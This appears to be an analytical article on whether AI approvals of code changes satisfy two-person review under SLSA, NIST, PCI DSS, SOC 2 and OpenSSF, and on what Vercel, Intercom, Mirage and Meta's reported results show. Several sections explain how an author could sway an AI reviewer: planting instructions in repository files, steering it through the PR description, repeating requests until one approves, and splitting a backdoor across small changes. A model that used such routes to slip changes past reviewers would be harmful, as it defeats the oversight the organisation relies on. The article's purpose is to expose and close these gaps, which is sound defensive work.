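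Administrators could reduce this risk by excluding the instruction files from the paths Copilot may approve, though there are quite a few to cover. Besides Copilot's own instruction files, the reviewer reads AGENTS.md, which holds standing rules for any AI tool, and a folder of "skills", which are instructions for particular tasks. In July, GitHub added REVIEW.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md to the list. Some of these files also guide coding agents, so a mistaken statement in one of them about how refunds work could mislead both the agent that writes a change and the reviewer that checks it.

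Organisation administrators can also set default instructions for Copilot's reviews in all their repositories, according to GitHub's *Copilot organization custom instructions are generally available* (2026). These sit outside any branch, so Alice cannot edit them in a pull request, but the announcement does not explain what happens if instructions in her branch contradict them. GitLab Duo also accepts repository-specific instructions, according to GitLab's *Code Review Flow*, so GitLab will face the same problem if it lets Duo's approval count.

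The author can also influence Copilot's review through the pull request's title and description. She or her agent writes both, and GitHub puts them into the model's prompt along with the code. The July update also placed the reviewer behind a firewall by default, but the firewall restricts its network access and does not filter what the author tells it.

She can also choose how thoroughly Copilot reviews the code. GitHub makes its Balanced setting the default and recommends it over the cheaper Lite one for security-sensitive code. But the level a person selects when requesting a review, or has saved as a personal preference, overrides the repository and organisation defaults. GitHub mentions no minimum level in its guides for a review that ends in an approval.

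Finally, Alice can ask again if Copilot does not approve. GitHub's November post gives the example of an AI reviewer with a 60% chance of flagging a particular bug on each attempt. Three independent attempts have a 94% chance of flagging it at least once, which is GitHub's argument for combining several reviewers. But repeated attempts weaken the rule when an author can request separate reviews until one comes back clean. The chance that all three reviews flag the bug is only about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so there is about a 78% chance that at least one misses it. Real attempts are not fully independent, and combining reviewers makes each miss less likely. Still, Bob would remember that he had objected to the same code an hour earlier. GitHub's guides set no limit on repeated requests and do not require Copilot to resolve its earlier objections before approving.

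## What do security standards and auditors say about approvers that are not human?

Whether an AI can be the second party depends on which standard a company has promised to meet. SLSA requires two humans. The US government's catalogue of security controls refers to "individuals", which almost certainly means people. The payment card industry's standard requires human reviewers only when a company reviews its code manually. SOC 2, an audit that many software companies undergo to reassure customers, requires approval but does not specify who or what must give it. Vercel and Intercom, two software companies that let AI approve some changes, argue that their practice satisfies SOC 2.

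### Two humans under SLSA

SLSA 1.2's highest level for source code, Level 4, requires at least two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must agree to the final version, and their approval applies only to the repository and branch for which they gave it.

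This is stricter than GitHub's rule for its own coding agent. When Alice asks Copilot to change the refund calculation, Copilot uploads the change. Because Copilot is not a person, two humans must review the change on a strict reading. Her colleague Bob can be one of them, but Alice's request does not mean she has agreed to the finished version. If the team required two approvals on GitHub, it would need a third person, because GitHub would not count Alice's. GitLab fits SLSA more easily because it records Alice as the author, although that does not prove she has read the code.

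Two-person review in SLSA is meant to do more than catch bugs. An early version of SLSA's *Threats and mitigations* set the goal that every change should reflect the software producer's intent. Because an organisation's intent is hard to define, SLSA approximated it with the approval of two authorised representatives. An AI reviewer may be very good at spotting a wrong refund calculation. But if Alice proposes sending customers' addresses to an advertising company, the main question is whether the shop wants to do that, and she should not be able to decide that alone.

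Level 4 does not guarantee that the second human pays attention. SLSA's list of threats includes reviewers who approve without reading and reviewers tricked by malicious code that looks harmless, and SLSA says it addresses neither. Bob can therefore satisfy Level 4 without reading the code, while an AI that examines every line cannot. This makes some sense as a defence against insiders, since Alice at least has to involve Bob, but much less as a way to catch mistakes.

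An organisation can still count AI review towards SLSA Level 3, which requires the platform to enforce the technical controls the organisation has chosen. These could include a passing AI review. The organisation must document what the control means and which tool performs it, and enforce it continuously. It can also list the control under its own "ORG_SOURCE_" label in the signed statement to users about how the source was produced. Users would then know that an AI had reviewed the code without mistaking this for two-party review.

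### When a robot may skip review

SLSA has a separate role for software, called the trusted robot. This is automation that the organisation has authorised to act "in explicitly defined contexts" and whose "identity and codebase cannot be unilaterally influenced". This means that no single person should be able to log in as the robot or change its program. Otherwise, that person could avoid review by making the robot submit the change.

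SLSA allows an organisation to give a trusted robot a permanent exception to a policy, such as permission to merge changes without two-person review. Its examples are Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating third-party packages, and bots that move code between repositories.

The exception appears under the heading "Trusted Robot Contributions", and its examples are robots submitting their own changes, so it does not make a robot a trusted person who can review other people's work. If the shop exempts Dependabot, Dependabot can update a package without Bob's approval, but it still cannot replace Bob as the reviewer of Alice's refund code. An organisation might argue that "exception to a policy" is broad enough to cover an AI approving human work, but that reading would let organisations waive Level 4's two-human requirement whenever they chose.

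A coding agent fits the definition poorly, even when it submits its own changes, because its behaviour depends on what people ask it to do. GitLab's exemptions have the same problem. Alice could tell an agent to write a backdoor without touching its login or its program, so the agent might meet the definition's wording and still give her the power that the definition is meant to deny her. The shop could reduce this problem by limiting the agent to one fixed task, with instructions that nobody can change without a colleague's approval. But if the agent takes requests from anyone on the team, exempting it would in effect exempt the whole team.

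The same problem applies to an AI reviewer that takes instructions from the branch under review, as Copilot does. If those instructions count as part of the reviewer's codebase, the author can influence the reviewer without anyone else's involvement.

SLSA's documents are inconsistent about whether changes made by robots can be exempt from two-person review. The early threat page recommended human review even for files that a robot generates, but noted that this might be impractical and left open whether locked-down robots should be exempt. The requirements in version 1.2 allow such an exemption, but the threat page in the same version states that two people must review all changes, "even changes authored by robots", and recommends not counting the robot as one of the two. The requirements determine whether a project reaches Level 4, so a project can use the exemption and still qualify, but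 it then accepts the risk, which SLSA describes elsewhere, that an attacker takes over the exempt robot and submits malicious code.

The threat page also advises against exempting categories of change that look harmless. In its example, a project requires two-person review for everything except documentation, identified by the file extension ".md". An attacker submits a malicious program called help.md, which a person or an automated process later runs. This matters for companies that let an AI approve only documentation or other low-risk changes. An AI that reads the file is more likely to notice the program than a rule that checks only the filename, but the attacker still knows which category to imitate.

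### One person with two accounts

Someone who controls a bot account as well as their own can propose a change from one and approve it from the other. SLSA 1.2 lists this as a threat and calls it a common way to attack a project through a bot. To counter it, SLSA says the producer should track everyone who has permission to review and can also control a privileged bot on their own. The common solutions it suggests are to bar bots from contributing or reviewing code, or to require more human reviews when a bot is involved.

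The same passage already appeared in version 1.1 of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, but only as advice, because that version did not yet cover threats to source code. Version 1.2 added the source levels, including a requirement for two trusted persons.

Coding agents make this list of people much longer. Perhaps two administrators could control a bot that only updated version numbers, but anyone who can give a coding agent a task has some control over what it submits. On many teams that is every engineer, and those who can also approve pull requests belong on the list.

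SLSA gives even broader advice about accounts that can approve changes, saying that no one should be able to "control or influence" more than one of them. Read literally, this could rule out any AI reviewer that considers Alice's description of her change, even though that description would influence Bob too. A more reasonable test is whether Alice can change the standards by which the reviewer judges her work. If the shop's security team writes the AI reviewer's instructions and Alice cannot edit them, she has no more formal control over the AI than over Bob, although she might still be better at manipulating it.

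### Human approval in open-source standards

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that hosts SLSA, also publishes a shorter list of security requirements for open-source projects. The August 28 version of OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026) requires projects with many regular users to have "at least one non-author human approval" before merging a change. OpenSSF issued this version when some companies were already using AI approvals and just before GitHub began to offer them, so it is hard to argue that "human" approval could include approval by an AI.

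If an agent's own account opens the pull request, approval by Alice, who asked the agent for the change, appears to satisfy OpenSSF's requirement for a "non-author" approver. SLSA avoids this result by counting the trusted persons who agree to the change instead of looking for one person other than the author. An open-source project could prevent this by adopting GitLab's view that the requester is the author.

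Scorecard, an OpenSSF tool that automatically grades projects' security practices, had already excluded AI reviewers by 2024. Its documentation says that reviews by bots, including AI ones, "do not count as code review" because they provide no confidence that a second person understands the change, which matters if the author suddenly becomes unavailable. A better model would not overcome this objection, because it would not add another person who knows the code. Analysis by bots may still earn a project some credit in a different category, for tools that scan source code for flaws.

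Scorecard handles agents as authors less well. It deducts three points out of ten if a project has unreviewed changes by bots, seven if it has one unreviewed change by a human, and all ten if it has several by humans. If a project's recent changes all come from bots, it gives no score for code review. These rules were reasonable when bots mostly updated packages. If they were applied to coding agents, a project would lose fewer points for merging an agent's unreviewed work than a human's, and could get no score if agents wrote all its recent changes.

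### NIST's "individuals"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal agencies. Many private companies also use it. Three of its controls are relevant to the second party in a two-person review.

Control AC-5, on separation of duties, is the most general. It requires an organisation to identify the "duties of individuals requiring separation", as Open Security Architecture describes the current wording, and to set up people's access to match. According to the accompanying discussion, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, the purpose is to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", and one way to do so is to divide functions among "different individuals or roles".

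A company could argue that an AI reviewer fills a role, so assigning it approval separates that duty from Alice's. This argument has some merit if other people control the reviewer. In that case, Alice writes the code and the security team decides what the reviewer will accept, which she cannot change. But if she can adjust the reviewer herself, one individual holds both duties, whatever the company calls the roles. AC-5 also does not require two approvers for every code change, because the organisation decides which duties to separate.

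The other two controls concern dual authorisation, which NIST also calls two-person control. AC-3(2) covers privileged commands and other actions that the organisation selects. Its text in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* requires "the approval of two authorized individuals". CM-5(4) requires dual authorisation for changes. Its discussion, reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, calls for "two qualified individuals" with the skills to tell whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved. Both are also accountable for the change.

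NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* seems to use "individuals" to mean people. Someone defending an AI approver might infer that the word must mean something wider, because the document uses "human" elsewhere, in a control called "Human Reviews" for information that moves between systems when software cannot make the whole decision. But another control lists the possible sources and destinations of information as "organization; system; application; service; individual", which separates individuals from software. The document also gives individuals a right to see personal information about themselves.

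The shop also cannot hold an AI reviewer accountable, even if the reviewer has the skill that CM-5(4) requires, perhaps more of it than Bob has. It could name the engineer who runs the reviewer as the accountable individual, but she would be answering for a change she had never seen rather than deciding as a qualified individual that the change is correct.

NIST also suggests rotating the people who give dual authorisation, to make collusion harder. An AI reviewer will not take a bribe, but if the same model approves every change, an insider can study how it responds and try variations of a harmful change until it approves one. Switching between models, or sending a random sample of changes to people, would restore some of the uncertainty that rotation creates.

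### Manual and automated review under PCI DSS

Alice's shop takes card payments, so it must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Version 4.0.1 contains a strict rule about who reviews code, but the rule begins with a condition. As the reference site WithPCI reproduces it, requirement 6.2.3.1 applies only if the company reviews its own software manually before release. In that case, each change needs two things:

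- a review by "individuals other than the originating code author" who know code-review techniques and secure coding practices
- review and approval by management before release

The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* counts someone with formal responsibility for releases as management if they are neither the author nor the reviewer. A small company therefore does not need an executive to read code, but besides the author and reviewer it may need a third person to approve the release.

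The broader requirement, 6.2.3, lets companies review code through "either manual or automated processes, or a combination of both", according to WithPCI. If a company relies entirely on an AI reviewer and treats this as an automated process, the rules about individuals and management in 6.2.3.1 do not apply, because they cover only manual reviews. Oddly, a company with one human reviewer must therefore also get management's approval, while a company with none is exempt from this rule. PCI DSS's other requirements for changing production systems still apply to both.

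The permission for automated review was presumably written for conventional code scanners, which look for known kinds of vulnerability. An AI reviewer does much more of Bob's work than a scanner does, such as asking whether the code suits its purpose, so an assessor could reasonably ask why it should be exempt from the conditions for a reviewer in Bob's position. But those conditions concern "individuals", and the text offers no obvious way to apply them to software.

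OpenSSF lists both AC-5 and 6.2.3.1 as related to its own requirement for human approval, but warns that such matches are not exact. For example, a company that meets PCI DSS with automated review alone has not met OpenSSF's requirement.

### SOC 2 and the company's own rule

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria for SOC 2 audits. Criterion CC8.1 covers changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures. It requires a company to authorise, design, develop or acquire, configure, document, test, approve and implement these changes to meet its objectives. It requires approval but does not mention a second person, a reviewer or a human.

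The company writes the detailed controls itself, and an auditor examines whether they meet the criteria. The wording of those controls can therefore determine whether an AI's approval is acceptable. If a control requires each change to be approved by "a colleague of the author", an AI's approval doesn't comply, however good the review was, but the same pull request would comply if the control also allowed approval by a designated AI reviewer.

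A May 2026 blog post arguing against AI approval (tianpan.co, 2026) does not keep this distinction. It quotes CC8.1 and a related criterion as requiring "authorized personnel" to review and approve all code changes, but that phrase is not in CC8.1. The phrase reads more like a control a company might write for itself, and a company with that control would have trouble calling an AI "personnel".

The post's main argument, which does not depend on the quotation, is that SOC 2, PCI DSS and US health data rules all assume that whoever approved a change understood it, and that AI-generated code has made this assumption false. The assumption is explicit in PCI DSS, which calls for knowledgeable reviewers, and in NIST's guidance, which calls for qualified ones. CC8.1 at most implies it, though an auditor may well have it in mind. The post also usefully points out that a SOC 2 report on an AI coding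 tool's vendor does not cover the customer's own process for changing code.

The standards differ on how many people would be involved if Alice asked an agent to change the refund calculation and the agent opened the pull request from its own account.

| Standard | Who must agree | Fewest humans for the agent's change |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA 1.2, Source Level 4 | Two trusted persons | Two |
| OpenSSF's baseline, for widely used projects | One human other than the author | One, if the agent counts as the author; two if Alice does |
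| NIST AC-3(2) and CM-5(4), where an organisation applies them | Two individuals | Two |
| NIST AC-5 | Depends on which duties the organisation separates | Not specified |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3.1, manual review | A knowledgeable individual other than the author, and management | Normally two, or three if Alice counts as the author |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3, automated review | No individual specified for the review | Not specified |
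| SOC 2 CC8.1 | Whoever the company's control names | Not specified |

### How Vercel and Intercom made their case

Vercel, which hosts websites, uses an AI model to sort changes by risk and lets its agent approve the low-risk ones. Vercel argues in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that compliance frameworks require a well-defined process for managing changes, "not specifically manual peer review". In its view, a company has to authorise, document, test and approve changes consistently, in a way an auditor can check.

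This is a fair description of CC8.1, so the argument is sound for SOC 2, which Vercel says it continued to meet. The same description would be wrong for SLSA Level 4 and NIST's dual authorisation, and right for PCI DSS only if the company chooses automated review.

Vercel also claims that the AI improved its process. Under mandatory human review, 52% of approvals had no documentation, whereas every pull request now has a written assessment with quotations from the code. The company also tracks each week how often it has to undo changes, and it sends risky changes to human reviewers. An auditor would probably welcome all of this. But the assessment covers only why the model rated a change low-risk, not whether the change is correct. A colleague who approved without comment may have checked that the code works and had nothing to add.

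Vercel developed the system with Kacee Taylor, its head of governance, risk and compliance. Her involvement shows that the company considered the question before it changed its rule. But she is an employee, and Vercel does not cite an outside auditor's opinion of the new process.

According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, the customer service software company approached its auditor, Schellman, before expanding AI approval. It worked with the firm "to confirm" that its automated reviews and the evidence they produce met SOC 2 and several other frameworks, including the information security standard ISO 27001 and the American health privacy law HIPAA. This is stronger support than an internal opinion, but it is Intercom's own account, and the company does not quote Schellman's conclusions or any conditions the firm attached.

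Intercom's main argument is that an auditor expects the same evidence whether a human or an AI approves a change. The company keeps the review comments, the decision, the test results and a record of the merge. This argument works for a criterion like CC8.1, which is mostly about what happened. It doesn't work for separation of duties, where an auditor mainly needs to know who approved the change. An engineer who approves her own work violates separation of duties even if the record is complete.

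Intercom adds that the human who ships a change remains accountable for it. That person is on the author's side of the review. Under NIST's dual authorisation, a second individual would also be accountable.

In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, posted on a forum run by Vanta, whose software helps companies prepare for audits, RK asked whether anyone had passed a SOC 2 audit without human approvers for some changes. RK also asked how others defined "approval" in their controls, what evidence their auditors had required, and how to stop Vanta's automatic check of pull request approvals from reporting every AI-approved merge as a failure. Compliance software may thus enforce a stricter rule than the SOC 2 criterion itself, at least until someone changes its settings.

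### What an auditor's acceptance proves

In a SOC 2 Type I report, the auditor judges whether a company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. The auditor might pick 25 changes from the company's records and check that each has an approval dated before its release.

If all 25 have one, this is good evidence that the shop follows its stated rule, and it gives customers some assurance that engineers do not routinely bypass the AI reviewer. A customer who cares whether a human approved the changes has to read the description of the control, because a clean result looks much the same whether the control is "a colleague approves each change" or "a colleague or an AI reviewer approves each change".

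The auditor's sample is very weak evidence of whether the reviewer would stop a dishonest employee. Suppose Alice splits a backdoor into four small changes, each harmless by itself, and the AI approves them all. If the auditor selects one, it will pass because it has an approval with a well-written explanation and the control operated as the shop described, even though the backdoor is in production.

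An auditor examining the control's design can learn more by asking who may edit the AI reviewer's instructions, whether an author can request another review after a refusal, and whether administrators can switch the reviewer off without anyone noticing. Even good answers would not show how often the reviewer recognises a malicious change. To measure that, the organisation would have to get people to write harmful changes and try to get them approved, then count how many the reviewer lets through.

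Human approvals have the same weakness to a degree. A sample of 25 changes that Bob approved does not prove that he read any of them, and he might have missed the backdoor too. But it does show that a second person approved each change, which an AI's approval cannot show.

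## What happened at companies that let AI approve changes?

Companies that let AI approve low-risk changes report that very few of those changes were later undone and that waits were much shorter. None has shown that an AI's approval is as safe as a human's, because they gave the AI the changes least likely to go wrong. Their systems also do different things. Vercel's model only estimates how risky a change is, while Intercom's agents look for errors in the code. Mirage combines an AI reviewer with a fixed list of sensitive files, and people check the AI's approvals after the changes are merged.

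### Vercel: approval by risk label

Vercel introduced AI approval in a repository that contains its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. Engineers there open more than 400 pull requests a week and used to wait an average of 29 hours between marking one as ready and merging it.

A Gemini model reads the diff, title and description of each pull request and labels the change HIGH or LOW risk. HIGH covers authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. LOW covers styling, tests, documentation, restructured code and features that are still switched off. The model must quote lines from the diff before it gives a label, so that the label is based on the code rather than the author's title. Whatever the label, a human must always review changes to 100 or more files and changes to any files with designated code owners.

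Vercel's agent approves any change that the model labels LOW risk, and Vercel describes no further step in which the AI looks for bugs. If Alice restyles the refund button and accidentally makes its text unreadable, the model could correctly label this a low-risk styling change, and the agent would approve it. Vercel's results therefore show what happens when a company stops requiring review of low-risk changes, but they show little about how well an AI reviews code.

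Vercel tuned the model to err toward labeling changes HIGH, since an unnecessary HIGH label only adds a human review. The model labels 93% of data integrity changes and 92% of security changes HIGH, compared with less than half a percent of styling and documentation changes. The remaining 7% of data integrity changes and 8% of security changes can merge without a human reviewer unless a fixed rule catches them.

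The rollout had three phases. In the first, the label was only informational, and Vercel spent about three weeks adjusting the model's instructions. In the second, the agent posted the label and its reasons on every pull request, with a link for reporting mistakes. In the third, the agent's approval counted as the required approval for changes labeled LOW.

Vercel decided in advance to stop if engineers turned against the system, if rollbacks (returns to an earlier deployed version) exceeded 7.2 a week, or if people later undid more than 5.1% of merged changes, three times the repository's usual revert rate of 1.7%. The revert limit was generous because low-risk changes rarely need reverting, and their revert rate could have risen tenfold without reaching it.

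### What zero reverts in 671 changes can show

During the experiment, 671 low-risk changes skipped review, and engineers reverted none of them. Another 513 low-risk changes got a review, and engineers reverted two (0.39%). Vercel concluded that skipping review "made no measurable difference".

With so few reverts, chance matters a lot. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit a count reasonably well, and it works even when the count is zero. For a share p of n changes, with z = 1.96, its limits are:

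(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With no reverts in 671 changes, the interval for the revert rate runs from zero to about 0.6%. With two in 513, it runs from about 0.1% to 1.4%.

Vercel therefore has good evidence that engineers revert fewer than about 0.6% of its unreviewed low-risk changes, below the 1% safety threshold it had set. Its evidence that review makes no difference is much weaker. True revert rates of 0.5% without review and 0.2% with it would fit both intervals, and would mean that skipping review more than doubles reverts. The data are also consistent with skipping review reducing reverts. Vercel would need about 5,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.8%. That is around seven months of pull requests in this repository, even if all of them were low-risk.

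The reviewed changes may also have been harder, because engineers could still ask for a review of a low-risk change, and people are more likely to ask when they are unsure. Engineers got a review for 43% of these changes, the same share that the 513 make up. 70% of the voluntary reviews contained no comments, so Vercel was mostly comparing unreviewed changes with changes that were reviewed without comment.

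Rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, and Vercel traced none of them to a change its agent had approved. One rollback followed an incident that began with a change to how the site redirects visitors. The model had labelled the change HIGH, and a human reviewed and approved it. In Vercel's view, the model caught the dangerous change and the human let it through. But the model had flagged the type of change rather than the fault in it, and would have given a correct redirect change the same label. The incident shows that a human reviewer can miss a serious mistake, but not that an AI approver would have found it.

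### Intercom: many reviewers for small changes

Intercom's system examines the code using separate agents. One assesses how well the author describes the problem, another checks whether the diff matches the description, and others look for unsafe code, logic errors and known bad patterns. The system also traces a change's effects through the rest of the codebase. In a test on old pull requests, it objected to a one-line text change. Intercom's engineers assumed the objection was a mistake, then found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

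Intercom's system refuses to approve large changes and asks the author to break them up. In a conference talk, DX's *Doubling the productivity of your engineering team using AI*, Intercom engineer Brian Scanlan thought the limit might be as low as 20 or 50 lines. A questioner in Fin's *Webinar Q&A* referred to a limit of 150. (Intercom also publishes under the name of Fin, its AI agent for customer support.) Scanlan also said that the AI will not approve a change without a test, and that its guidance excludes heavily used code and critical database transactions. Intercom drew up the criteria by analysing past pull requests, then had people grade a sample of the AI's decisions until they agreed with well over 90% of them.

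Fin's *2×*, a post by Intercom's chief technology officer, reports that within a few weeks AI had approved 19.2% of all merged pull requests with no human reviewer. Intercom started with its lowest-risk work, such as small bug fixes and the removal of old feature flags (switches that turn a feature on or off). Of the changes AI approved, 86% had 20 lines or fewer. They merged in a median of 14.6 minutes, compared with 75.8 minutes for the whole organisation, though small changes would probably have merged faster anyway.

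Intercom's direct evidence about AI approval comes from a pilot of just over 100 pull requests, none of which were reverted. In the first four weeks of wider use, another 497 changes written by Claude and approved by the AI system reached production. Intercom gives no separate revert count for these.

Intercom gives more prominence to a different comparison, between the revert rates of AI-written and human-written changes. In its backend code, which runs on the company's servers, the rate was 0.53% for AI-written changes and 5.39% for human-written ones. In the frontend, the part customers see, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. Intercom presents this as evidence that its AI approver's standards are at least as high as human reviewers'.

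But the comparison is based on who wrote the code, not who approved it. Agents drove more than 93% of Intercom's pull requests, while AI approved about 19%. Even if agents wrote every change that AI approved, humans approved roughly four out of five agent-written changes. If the revert rates cover a similar period, the low rate for AI-written code mostly reflects code that humans approved.

The gap also does not prove that AI writes safer code, because people choose which tasks to give it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that engineers revert 0.3% of routine changes and 8% of difficult ones, whoever writes them. If 97% of the AI's changes are routine, its revert rate will be 0.53%. If only 34% of the humans' changes are routine, their rate will be 5.4%. The choice of tasks would then explain the whole tenfold gap. At a company where agents write nearly everything, the few changes that people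 still write by hand may well be unusual ones, such as emergency repairs or problems that an agent failed to solve.

Size could have a similar effect. A 500-line change has more places for a mistake than a ten-line one, and an engineer who finds one mistake may revert the whole change. Intercom has published the sizes of the changes AI approved, but not the sizes of AI-written and human-written changes in general, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to size.

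Two more of Intercom's arguments are weaker than they look. Downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% over 11 months, even though deployments doubled, but AI had been approving changes for only the last few weeks of that period, so its approvals can't account for most of the improvement. Intercom also points out that humans had approved every past product change that caused an outage, but this was bound to be true when humans approved every change. It shows that human reviewers miss things, but not whether they miss more than AI does.

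Scanlan expects engineers to shape their work so that AI will approve it. Intercom welcomes this because it encourages small changes, which are easier to test and undo. The incentive is useful for honest engineers, but a limit on the size of each pull request doesn't stop a dishonest one from spreading a harmful change across several.

### Mirage: fixed paths and a weekly check

*10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* describes how the software company Mirage uses a list of sensitive file paths, rather than a model, to decide which changes are risky. The list covers infrastructure, deployment scripts, login tokens, customer encryption, changes to the database structure, and the package lists that bring in outside code. If a pull request touches any of these, a human other than the author must approve the whole pull request. The files that contain and enforce the list are also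 on it, so an author can't reclassify their own change without a colleague's approval.

Any other change needs one approval, which can come from an AI reviewer that runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus. The reviewer comments on the diff and recommends approving it or requesting changes. A separate program turns this into a formal review from a bot account. If the recommendation is ambiguous, the program requests changes.

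Fixed paths are harder to manipulate than Vercel's classifier, because the wording of a pull request can't alter which files it changes. But they don't account for what a change does. If Alice's shop forgot to list the file with its refund formula, a change that doubled every refund would count as low-risk, and only the AI reviewer could stop it. A model that reads the diff would probably notice that the change affected payments. A company can use both methods and require human review when either indicates high risk, as Vercel does with its code owners.

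Every week, people at Mirage review all the changes that AI approved and use any gaps they find to improve their tools. This could be a lot of work, because most changes may skip human approval. Someone shared the post on the forum Hacker News under the title "We don't require human review on most PRs anymore". But the weekly review recovers some of what is lost when AI approves changes. If the reviewer is not the author, a second person learns about the code and may catch a mistake that the AI missed.

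By then, the change may have been in production for a week. That delay is tolerable if the change rounds prices incorrectly, because the shop can fix the error and refund customers. But if the change copied customers' addresses to an outsider on the first day, a later review can't get them back. Reviewers may also be more reluctant to object after a merge, because colleagues may already have built on the code. Review after merging can find and deter bad changes, but it doesn't satisfy a rule that two people must agree to a change before it goes in.

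The number of problems reviewers find in Mirage's weekly reviews would be better evidence than a revert rate, because they look at every change instead of waiting for one to fail.

### Disagreements about what is low-risk

Customer.io, which sells messaging software, judges a change's complexity separately from its quality. Bates explains in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the company's system first rates complexity by how many lines, files and components a change affects, then raises the rating if the change touches a sensitive area such as permissions. It then considers tests and other safeguards. Good tests increase confidence in a complicated change but don't make it simpler, so a major restructuring still goes to a human no matter how well its author has tested it. AI approves more than 60% of Customer.io's pull requests.

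In the company's example of a good catch, a background job needed only a user's ID and activity figures. The developer gave it an existing object that contained these, and the tests passed. But the object also contained the user's name and email address, which an outside service would have stored. The AI traced the data through the code and sent the change to a human.

Rewind, which backs up other companies' data, disagrees with Intercom about how much the size of a change matters. North (2026) argues in *Review is the bottleneck now* that a 12-line change can lock a database table with 50 million rows and take the service down, while 3,000 lines of automatically generated code may be harmless. Rewind therefore uses more than a dozen specialist AI reviewers to look for problems, and ordinary code turns their findings into a risk grade and a verdict. Rewind also requires human approval for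 changes to certain files in each repository. AI proposed the lists of files, and people checked and amended them.

North is right that size is a poor measure of danger, but a size limit still works when the reviewer has overlooked a problem. A grade based on the reviewer's findings will be too low in those cases. Rewind's reserved files provide some protection against this.

Rewind's AI can also approve changes that agents write, but a human must merge them and becomes accountable for them. North regards this as separation of duties. The rule does prevent software from writing and releasing code with no human involved. But if the person who requested the change also merges it, she is the only human who has agreed to it, and she may not have read it.

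Camunda, which makes software for automating business processes, has a simpler written rule for one of its teams. Its *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes* requires another person to review each change by default (the "4-eye principle"), but accepts an AI review instead for documentation, typos, configuration changes, internal tools and simple fixes to testing and release processes. Mirage treats several of these as high-risk, including its automated testing and release scripts. A change to a release script can affect everything the company deploys, so Mirage's caution seems justified, though it would slow down a team that works on such scripts all day. Camunda's rule also requires only that the AI review the change, not that it approve it.

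PostHog sells analytics tools to software developers. According to its *10,000 PRs a month is easy*, the company's AI approver handles 20% of pull requests and considers how well the author knows the part of the system being changed. This is a sensible way to reduce mistakes, but it is counterproductive against a malicious insider, because the engineer who knows the code best is also best able to hide something in it.

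Several of these companies report no failures at all, but the number of changes behind that claim varies.

| Company | Reported failures among AI-approved changes | Highest true rate that fits (95% Wilson limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | No reverts in 671 | 0.6% |
| Customer.io (Bates) | No production incidents in over 500, across three months | 0.8% |
| Intercom, pilot | No reverts in just over 100 | 3.7% |
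| Rewind (North) | No reverts or incidents in two weeks | Unknown, since Rewind gives no number of changes |

In the first of Rewind's two weeks, the AI posted verdicts that had no effect on merging. North calls the results directional and warns that many of the approved changes were one-line updates to the company's own libraries.

Rewind also reports that when a human reviewed a change the AI had approved, the two agreed about 99% of the time. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because humans approve nearly all low-risk changes. At Vercel, reviewers requested changes on only 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. A program that approved all of them unread would have agreed with the reviewers about 98 or 99% of the time. To learn whether an AI has good judgement, a company needs to look at the few changes that deserved a refusal.

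### Meta: hundreds of thousands of changes

Meta has by far the largest numbers. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. Its changes were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. With this many changes, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

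However, RADAR's selection of changes could explain most of it. Before an AI reviewer sees a typical change, a separate model predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident. By default, RADAR admits only the 5% of human-written changes with the lowest predicted risk. The limit can be 50% for some automated sources with good records. The AI reviewer must then place every part of the change in a safe category, such as deleting unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least eight out of ten.

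Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk model's accuracy with an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes contain 60% of those that cause incidents. The incident rate would be six times the average in that group (60/10) and less than half the average in the other 90% (40/90), a 13.5-fold difference. Sorting the changes would produce this difference even if they were all reviewed the same way. RADAR's stricter limits and its AI reviewer could widen it.

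The published rates also cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not merge itself. Some of those presumably went on to human reviewers, so the rates don't isolate what happens when AI makes the final decision.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. They report that experts at Meta examined each incident and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which seems to mean that a human would not have caught them. This comparison with human review is the relevant one, but it relies on the judgement of the company's own experts, who already knew how each change had turned out.

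Some of Meta's precautions would be useful elsewhere. The company checks 60 days of history before it lets RADAR merge changes from one of its standard AI tasks, and a single production incident in that time disqualifies the task. It also caps how many changes each task may merge in a day. After RADAR approves an automated change, a delay gives people time to reject it before it takes effect. For changes by human authors, RADAR can allow an immediate merge with a human review afterwards, much as Mirage does, or waive human review if the change meets stricter criteria.

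### What a revert rate misses

A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change. A new refund formula that underpays a few customers by a cent may stay in place for years. Even when engineers notice a mistake, they often repair it with another change instead of reverting the first. PostHog counted 4,868 pull requests in June 2026, including nine with the title prefix "revert" and 1,997 labelled as fixes. If even 1% of those fixes repaired a mistake in a recent change, there would be more than twice as many such repairs as reverts.

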